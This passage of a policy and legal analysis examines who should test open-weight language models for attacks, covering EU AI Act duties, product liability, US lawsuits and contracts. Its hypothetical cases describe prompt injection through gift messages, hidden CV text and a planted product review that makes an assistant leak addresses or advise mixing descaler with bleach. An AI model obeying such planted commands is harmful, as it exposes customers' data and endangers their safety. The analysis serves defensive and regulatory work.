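The retailer could have found this weakness by putting commands in a few gift messages and watching what happened. Cobbe and colleagues observe that firms deploying a model often lack information about its training and testing, but the retailer didn't need any for this test. Its objection that it has no access to the training data and can't know what the model learned would be much stronger for a hidden backdoor. The retailer also chose the model, and it could have looked for one with published results on planted instructions.

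The deployer can also object to the waste. If a general test of resistance to planted commands costs $30,000 and 1,000 firms each run it, they spend $30 million to learn what the developer could have found out for $30,000. This is the deployer's best argument, and there is no good reply to it when a test would give every firm the same result. But no developer could have tested the retailer's combination of gift messages, instructions and order records, so the retailer still has to test that itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same assumption in their guidance on open-weight models, which gives enterprises work of their own.

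The deployer had ways to prevent the harm even if, as it may still complain, it can't repair the model. The retailer can alter its copy, but it probably lacks the skill to make the model more robust without damaging it. It could instead have restricted the assistant's access or postponed the launch, and a warning from the developer would have helped it make those decisions better.

### Dividing the work by task

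Much of the disagreement disappears when we ask who should do each task instead of who is responsible for robustness as a whole. The table assumes a free open-weight model that many firms use. Under the profit principle, the deployer is responsible for every task because it gains most directly. If the developer charged for the model, that column would list both parties.

When the other three principles agree, it seems best to follow them and let profit influence only who pays. A company that earns money from a free model could help pay for an independent test. Responsibility for repairs is harder to assign. The developer should publish a corrected version if it still promotes the model, and the deployer should install it and limit the assistant's access in the meantime. A hobbyist may be unable to afford testing or repairs, but can at least state that nobody has tested the model. A deployer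 that uses it anyway also becomes responsible for the baseline testing.

Incident reporting requires both the retailer and the developer. The retailer has the logs, but the developer can more easily warn other firms that use the same model, by publishing a notice like Drupal's.

| Task | Control | Knowledge | Profit | Least cost | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adversarial testing | Developer | Developer | Deployer | Developer | Yes: profit selects the deployer |
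| Disclosure of results and gaps | Developer | Developer | Deployer | Developer | Yes: profit selects a party that doesn't have the results |
| Tests for the specific use | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | None |
| Filters | Deployer | Developer for the model's weak points, deployer for its users' messages | Deployer | Developer to supply a general filter, deployer to adapt and run it | Partly: over who supplies the filter |
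| Incident reports | Deployer to report, developer to warn others | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer to report, developer to warn others | Partly: over who warns other firms |
| Repair of the model | Developer for new versions, deployer for its own copy | Developer | Deployer | Developer if many firms use the model, otherwise each deployer | Yes: the principles divide most here |

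## What regulation requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act tries to assign these tasks in detail, but it requires adversarial testing of only some models and products. Developers of the largest models must do this testing. From December 2027, firms that build AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring will also have to make them resistant to attack. The retailer's customer-service assistant is in neither group, and US state laws on frontier AI wouldn't help much either.

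### Providers, deployers and the retailer's role

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider" and distinguishes models from AI systems. According to the European Commission, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds components such as a user interface. Anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name is also a provider, under the Act's definition shown with *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

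The retailer combined a model with instructions, filters and order records and launched the resulting assistant under its own name, so it is both the assistant's provider and its deployer. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, it would normally be only the deployer. Under the Act, providers must do most of the work of making a system safe.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The retailer has the last three roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's division of roles.

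### What developers must tell firms that build on their models

The duties for models apply to "general-purpose" models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much computing, so most language models on the retailer's shortlist would qualify. The rules also cover developers outside the EU that offer their models for download there.

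Article 53 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*) requires the developer to record how it tested the model and what it found, and to give regulators this record on request. The developer must also give firms that build on the model information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a developer must document for firms that integrate its model. This includes the model's intended tasks, use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence and input formats, the tools needed to integrate it, and a description of the data used for training and testing. The list does not include safety test results, so a developer could complete it without revealing whether the model follows commands planted in its input.

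The retailer could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires knowing its main weaknesses. That seems a fair reading of Article 53, since Annex XII sets only a minimum. But the developer initially decides how much detail is enough, and if it never ran an adversarial test, it has no results to pass on.

### The exemption for open-source models

Many developers of open-weight models don't have to prepare either set of documents. Article 53 exempts a model if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it freely, and if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission adds that the developer must not monetise the model. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but the retailer wouldn't learn from either how the model responds to attacks.

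In the survey of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, 61.4% had permissive licences, so the exemption could cover most of the models that firms like the retailer download. It does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

The Commission justifies this by saying that open-source models support research and are transparent because they are open. This is true for a researcher who can download the weights and attack them, but for a retailer without that skill, published weights are a poor substitute for a published attack success rate.

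Under the exemption, a developer that releases its model under Apache 2.0 may owe the retailer no documentation, even though the retailer can use the model. If the developer instead forbids commercial use, it probably owes full documentation because it doesn't grant free use, but then the retailer can't use the model.

A separate use policy, like the one Thinking Machines Lab published with Inkling, makes the open-source exemption from documentation less certain. If the policy is binding, a regulator could argue that the model isn't really free to use and so doesn't qualify. If it isn't binding, the exemption is safer, but the policy's bans are only advice. This matters only if Inkling falls outside the systemic-risk rules, which don't exempt open-source models from documentation.

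A research-only label doesn't remove these duties by itself. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes research and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Commission treats offering a download as placing the model on the market. The Act also excludes models that exist solely for scientific research, but a developer would probably struggle to claim this exemption for a model whose licence lets any business use it.

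### Adversarial testing of the largest models

The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models only in Article 55, which applies to models with "systemic risk". These are models whose advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets this threshold, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

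A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of words the model learns from). A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. One with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 and exceed it. A firm can therefore build a capable assistant on a model whose developer has no duty to test it adversarially.

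Even a developer above the threshold may not test what the retailer needs. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. That clearly covers jailbreaks that produce instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not a gift message that makes one shop's assistant leak an address, unless the developer treats the hijacking of many agents as a systemic risk. The developer also has no explicit duty to send the test results to the retailer.

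### When fine-tuning makes a firm the model's provider

The retailer is very unlikely to have taken over the developer's duties by training the model on its old support tickets. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its documentation has to cover only the changes and the new training data.

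Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this takes about 9 × 10^18 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original training compute. The retailer would need about 67,000 times as much to reach the one-third threshold. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives an absolute figure of a third of 10^23 operations, about 3,700 times what the retailer used.

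Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) calls the threshold an "indicative criterion". The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a small firm can reasonably rely on them for now.

The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even well-meaning fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without anyone noticing. The retailer's training run could do so with thousands of times less computing power than the threshold.

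A much lower threshold would force many small firms to write documentation for models they had barely changed. A better rule might require firms that fine-tune a model to repeat a short set of attacks, which would cost far less than taking on the developer's duties. The guidelines don't include an intermediate duty like this.

### Who can enforce the duties for models

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the retailer may still find that an older model lacks the required documents. If a developer breaks the rules, a firm that builds on its model can complain under the Act to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

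The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. The office can inspect premises and order a company to give it access to a system. The retailer's assistant runs on another company's model, so a national authority supervises the assistant while the Commission supervises the model. Either regulator could find it hard to notice a weakness that appears only when the model and the assistant are combined.

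### Robustness of high-risk systems

The Act's strictest duties for ordinary companies apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others are for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that only certain uses in these areas count, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

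The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the model to rank him first, and the law requires the system's provider to deal with this.

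Article 15 doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing, though it is hard to see how a provider could show that its system resists attacks without trying some. The article also doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. If hidden instructions work in 3% of CVs, the provider has to decide whether that is an "appropriate level" of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the relevant provisions of Articles 15 and 55.

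The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require it to state an attack success rate. An employer that buys a screening tool might therefore learn that the tool is 92% accurate but not how often hidden instructions manipulate its output.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

If the retailer buys a screening tool and uses it as the seller intended, the seller is responsible for its robustness. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's own duties as a deployer:

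- follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell job applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them

None of these duties requires the retailer to attack the system before using it. This is sensible if the seller has tested it well, but otherwise the retailer may discover the problem only through monitoring, after some applicants have already gained an unfair advantage.

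### How information must pass along the supply chain

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. This happens if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants would therefore be responsible for its robustness.

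The original provider then has to cooperate, which since the Omnibus includes handing over adequate technical documentation, warning the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and giving it access for testing where relevant. This is closer to what the retailer needs than anything in Annex XII. However, the original provider is released from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives that statement a definite legal effect that many disclaimers in model cards lack.

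A different rule covers companies that supply only a component, such as a model. They must have a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's paper, which predates the Omnibus, described this rule as covering suppliers of systems, tools, services and components. The amended rule also lists AI models.

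Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need the written agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer may therefore be exempt from the Article 53 duty to document its open-source model for everyone, but still need an agreement with a firm that uses the model for hiring. It is unclear how this would work for a model that thousands of people download without contacting the developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, but they won't help a retailer if the developer doesn't reply.

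### A ban that requires safeguards against misuse

The Omnibus also added a ban that requires providers of some ordinary products to guard against misuse. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says that from 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A provider can break this rule without intending its system for that purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

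According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, providers should take account of foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards and correct problems that come to light. The recitals list refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

This robustness requirement is stronger than the one for the retailer's text assistant and applies whether or not the system is high-risk. It also shows that lawmakers can require protection against a particular misuse without making every developer run every kind of test.

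### US state laws

US state laws on frontier AI cover far fewer developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how much third-party evaluators were involved.

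The California law covers incidents such as those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about planted instructions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois' SB 315 is also aimed at large developers.

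These laws would give little direct help to a firm that deploys a smaller model. They might still help a firm choosing between a small open-weight model and a hosted frontier model, because the frontier developer has to publish something about its testing.

A 2024 Colorado law gave developers and deployers separate duties for AI used in important decisions, including hiring. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's evaluation and known risks, while deployers had to assess its impact and notify the people affected. These duties were meant to prevent discrimination, so they would not necessarily have led anyone to test for hidden instructions. Colorado later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. Summaries of the 2024 version may be outdated, so a firm that hires there would need to check the current text and start date.

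### One model, two uses

Suppose the retailer is in the EU and has fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence and its developer doesn't monetise it. The model card contains one vague sentence about safety. The retailer first uses the model to answer customers' questions, then builds a second system on it to rank applicants for jobs in its shops.

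| | Customer service, now | Ranking applicants, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data | The same, and agrees in writing on the information and help the retailer needs |
| Retailer as provider of the system | Makes sure customers know they are talking to an AI system | Manages risks, documents the system and makes it robust under Article 15 |
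| Retailer as deployer | Supports its staff's understanding of AI | The same, and oversees the system, keeps logs and informs applicants |
| Who must test adversarially | Nobody under the AI Act | The retailer, in effect |

In customer service, the retailer's main duty is to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. This is one of the transparency rules that, according to *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026), have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Act would allow the launch even if neither the developer nor the retailer had done any adversarial testing. The developer is not required to do it because its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, nor is the retailer, because customer service isn't a high-risk use.

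EU data-protection law still requires the retailer to secure customers' personal data and to test its security measures regularly. For an assistant that can open order records, that may well mean checking whether a message can make it reveal someone else's address. But the duty depends on the data the assistant can reach, so it offers little protection against dangerous advice from an assistant with no access to personal data.

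Using the model to rank applicants makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer would have to protect that system against hidden instructions in CVs, although it can't easily fix the model and the developer may never have tested for them. If the developer won't agree to supply the necessary information, the retailer would be wise to choose another model. It could also buy a finished screening tool. The seller would then be responsible for robustness, and the retailer would have only a deployer's duties.

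If the retailer starts using its screening system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply unless it later changes the system's design significantly. Replacing the model with a more robust one might count as such a change. The retailer would then have a legal reason to keep the weaker model, even if applicants had already learned to manipulate it.

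## Who is liable when a poorly tested model causes harm

A firm can have to compensate someone its product injures even if it broke no rule on testing. Suppose the retailer also sells cleaning products, and its assistant reads customer reviews to answer questions about them. A prankster hides a command in a review of a descaler, and the assistant tells a customer to mix the descaler with bleach. She does, and the chlorine gas puts her in hospital for a week. She loses €60,000 in medical costs and earnings. The developer had reported one refusal test in its model card and told deployers to do their own testing. The retailer had done no adversarial testing.

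In the EU, the customer could probably recover the whole sum from the retailer without proving that anyone was careless. Her case would be less certain in the US, mainly because courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product".

### Defective software under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took care. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) The new rules apply to the retailer's assistant if it launches after that date. A developer that released its model earlier could argue that its liability still depends on the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

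The new Directive lists software as a product. Under its recitals, the method of supply doesn't matter, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The retailer built the assistant, so it is the manufacturer. If it had bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the manufacturer, but the retailer could become liable too by presenting the assistant as its own.

The retailer's best defence may be that the dangerous advice was only information. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper with harmful advice about a horseradish treatment wasn't a defective product. The customer could reply that her complaint is about the software, which followed a stranger's command. Her argument seems stronger, because a reader can't take control of a newspaper,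 but it is untested under the new rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements. The prankster's role doesn't reduce what the retailer owes the customer, but the customer's own carelessness can, so the retailer would point to any warning about bleach on the descaler's label.

The Directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover a leaked address by itself, so the victim of the gift-message leak would probably have to rely on data-protection law or national negligence law.

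### When the developer of the model is liable too

The customer could also sue the developer, because the maker of a defective component is liable if that component makes the finished product defective. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026), the German bill applied this rule to component makers that had consented to the integration. A developer that publishes a model for others to build on has probably consented.

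The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist would normally qualify, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting probably would not. This test differs from the one in the AI Act, so a developer may owe the retailer no documentation and still be liable to the retailer's customer.

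If a hobbyist's model caused the accident, the retailer would still be liable, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product. However, the retailer would have nobody to share the cost with.

A commercial developer has three main defences:

- It can blame the retailer's design, which let strangers' reviews reach the model unfiltered.
- It can show that the defect probably arose after release, for example when the retailer fine-tuned the model on its support tickets. The German trade publication Computer Weekly, in *Produkthaftung und KI*, suggests that training an AI on one's own data could make a firm liable as a manufacturer.
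- It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is weak here because tests for planted commands already existed. A developer can't use this defence merely because it never ran them.

How long the developer remains responsible is less clear. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that can supply updates still controls its product and can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A court would have to decide whether a developer keeps control if it can publish a fix for its open-weight model but can't install it for the retailer.

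### Getting evidence from the companies

The customer's chat log may be enough for her to win against the retailer. If she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused her injury, the court presumes the assistant was defective unless the retailer proves otherwise. Advice to mix bleach with descaler looks like such a malfunction.

The claimant has a harder case against the developer, because she must show that the model itself was defective and the developer holds the test records. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

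A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and others that the claimant hasn't sued, though a supplier's refusal doesn't create a presumption of a defect. A customer who sued only the retailer might therefore obtain the developer's test results. At a hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that national lawmakers had the power to add this rule, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

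A disclosure order can't produce the results of a test the developer never ran. But if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the customer to prove a defect, she may have to show only that the defect is likely.

A customer's rights also depend on whether her country has put the Directive into national law. The deadline was 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 countries had draft laws. Seven had taken only initial steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. If a country is late, a customer there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

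National laws will also differ on some points. For example, Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for technically complex cases, though the Directive may not permit this.

### The same accident in the United States

In the US, the customer would rely mainly on state law, which varies. She could combine several claims.

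**Negligence.** She would have to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the retailer could have tested the model and fixed the problem for $2,000, and this would have removed three quarters of a 2% annual chance of a $200,000 injury. The precaution would have been worth $3,000 a year, so skipping it looks unreasonable. With a 1% chance, it would have been worth only $1,500 a year. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but testing the model with a few planted reviews would have been cheap.

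A **design defect** claim doesn't usually depend on carelessness. Courts in some states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The customer could point to a comparable open model that resisted planted commands better as evidence against the developer. But the claim requires a product, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

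A firm may be liable for failure to warn if it didn't warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. The developer could reply that it told the retailer to test the model and reasonably expected the retailer to protect its own customers. That reply would be stronger if the model card had named planted commands as a danger.

A component supplier is normally liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made that product defective. A company that makes sound bolts isn't liable merely because someone used them in a badly designed swing. If an AI developer only published a model's weights, a customer harmed by an assistant built on the model would have to prove that the model itself was defective. If the developer's engineers helped build the assistant, the customer could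 also argue that they substantially participated in the integration and that it made the assistant defective.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

American courts have rarely ruled on these questions, and none of the leading chatbot cases involves a retailer that built an assistant on someone else's open-weight model.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that the design of the Character.AI app contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, assuming for that ruling that Garcia's allegations were true. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, as Winston & Strawn explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025).

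The judge also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the allegations that supported this, including that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models". A developer that releases a model as a free download usually doesn't participate in this way.

No jury tested Garcia's allegations. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The ruling on products therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other judges don't have to follow. A California court, by contrast, held that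 social media platforms weren't products but let negligence claims proceed.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in California in August 2025. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A California court has since coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The coordination order is procedural, and no court appears to have since ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in *Raine*.

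Two orders on 13 April 2026 also left liability undecided:

- In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal judge refused to halt a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, even though a related case was under way in state court. He found the two cases different enough to continue together, Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).
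- In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The developer of a downloaded model would have no account to suspend.

Lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to the bleach accident, because a third party directly caused the harm. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the gunman's crimes and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

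The retailer and the developer could make a similar argument about the prankster, but it would probably be weaker, because resisting this kind of manipulation is part of being a safe assistant and both firms could have foreseen an attempt.

### What a candid card does in court

A frank model card can help one side's case and hurt the other's. The table shows how four possible statements might affect the injured customer's case.

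| What the card contains | Her case against the developer | Her case against the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about planted commands | She can argue that the developer failed to warn, but may struggle to prove it knew | The retailer had no specific warning, though it could have run a test |
| "This model may produce harmful content" | Much the same, since the warning doesn't tell anyone what to fix | Much the same |
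| "We did not test resistance to planted commands" | The developer warned about the gap, but knew it had left a danger unexamined | The retailer knew that it had to run this test |
| "Planted commands worked in 9% of our tests" | The developer gave a useful warning, but knew about the weakness when it released the model | The retailer ignored a specific danger |

The more specific the warning, the worse the retailer's position. The warning helps the developer against a claim that it failed to warn, but it is also evidence that the developer knew about the weakness, which supports a negligence claim. Under the EU Directive, the customer doesn't have to prove that either firm knew about the weakness. A warning in the model card is still relevant to how much safety people could expect, but the customer had probably never heard of the model, let alone read its card.

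OpenAI has successfully relied on warnings before, in a defamation case about false statements ChatGPT made about the radio host Mark Walters. It argued that it had warned users in its terms that the system "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). The court refused to dismiss the case at first but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the warnings. The warnings mattered because defamation depends on whether a reader would take the statement as fact. They had also reached the ChatGPT user, whereas the bleach customer saw no warning from the developer.

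### Whether liability discourages disclosure

A developer's lawyer might advise it to publish as little as possible, because a plaintiff can quote any admission in court. But publishing little also carries legal risks. The plaintiff can argue that the developer's silence was a failure to warn, and a court may order the developer to hand over the results it left out.

Suppose 100 firms use a model with a weakness its developer knows about, and without a warning an average of one customer a year suffers a $200,000 injury. If the developer pays 30% of the loss, silence costs it $60,000 a year. If it publishes the weakness and half the firms fix their systems, injuries halve. Even if courts then make the developer pay 50% because it admitted that it knew, its cost falls to $50,000 a year. But if only a tenth of the firms fix their systems, that 50% share raises its cost to $90,000.

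With these numbers, and ignoring lost sales, being candid saves the developer money only if it prevents more than 40% of the injuries. A vague warning that nobody can act on would prevent few, so it is a poor compromise for the developer as well. The 50% share is pessimistic, because a court might put more of the blame on a firm that ignored a specific warning.

Liability could still discourage developers from testing, since a court can't order them to disclose results that don't exist. Failing to test for a well-known weakness is harder to justify, because American courts ask what the developer should have known, and the EU defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have found out. Developers have more reason to avoid looking for unusual weaknesses that a court might accept they couldn't have anticipated.

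Developers can also be sued for overstating their models' safety. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it made unfounded safety claims and released models after insufficient testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas alleges that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and OpenAI has defended its work on safeguards (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). No court has upheld these allegations, but prosecutors have less reason to bring such a case against a developer that publishes its failed tests.

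Existing rules also reduce a developer's legal risk when it corrects a card after an accident. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement, such as a new warning, to prove that the firm was negligent. The rule doesn't protect an admission made before the accident. If lawmakers adopt Reuel and colleagues' proposal to protect good-faith reporting, the protection should only bar using the report as evidence. If it also excused the defect, a developer could avoid liability for a dangerous model by describing it honestly.

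### How contracts divide the bill

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality, and a disclaimer in an "as is" licence means the buyer gets no such promise. A liability cap limits what one firm can recover from another. An indemnity is one firm's promise to cover another's losses.

Suppose the retailer has paid the customer €60,000 and the developer's fair share under national law is 40%. How much each firm ends up paying depends on what they agreed.

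| Agreement between the firms | Developer pays | Retailer pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | €24,000 | €36,000 | €60,000 |
| A valid disclaimer of all the developer's liability | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| A cap of €6,000, equal to one year's fees | €6,000 | €54,000 | €60,000 |
| The developer indemnifies the retailer in full | €60,000 | €0 | €60,000 |

The customer receives the same amount in every row because she isn't a party to the agreement. Under the Directive, she can claim the full amount from either liable firm, and neither can use a contract, including the retailer's website terms, to limit what it owes her.

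American law protects her less. She never accepted the developer's licence, so its disclaimer would seldom defeat her injury claim. If she accepted the retailer's terms, the retailer might try to enforce a waiver or an arbitration clause, and courts sometimes uphold such terms. Many states also make each defendant pay only its own share of at least some losses, so she may need to sue both firms.

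A retailer using a free model is most likely in the second row of the table, because open licences usually disclaim liability. National law may limit these disclaimers. The Directive expressly lets a firm give up its right to recover money from a small software company, but has no equivalent provision for a larger developer. A court could infer from this that larger developers can't obtain the same protection, or could leave the question to ordinary contract law.

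A retailer that pays for a hosted model has a contract to examine, but the terms are not necessarily better. They may cap the provider's liability at a small sum or make the retailer indemnify the provider. Reed Smith advises companies to check who must supply safety updates and whether a supplier must provide the information needed to defend a claim. The retailer should also check whether any indemnity covers injuries, since one limited to copyright claims would not cover the bleach accident.

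An indemnity also depends on the developer being able to pay. If the developer goes bankrupt or has no assets the retailer can reach, the retailer still owes the customer. Reed Smith therefore recommends also checking insurance, including its exclusions. A small retailer that can't afford to sue the developer is probably better off with a policy that covers injuries from its assistant than with an indemnity.
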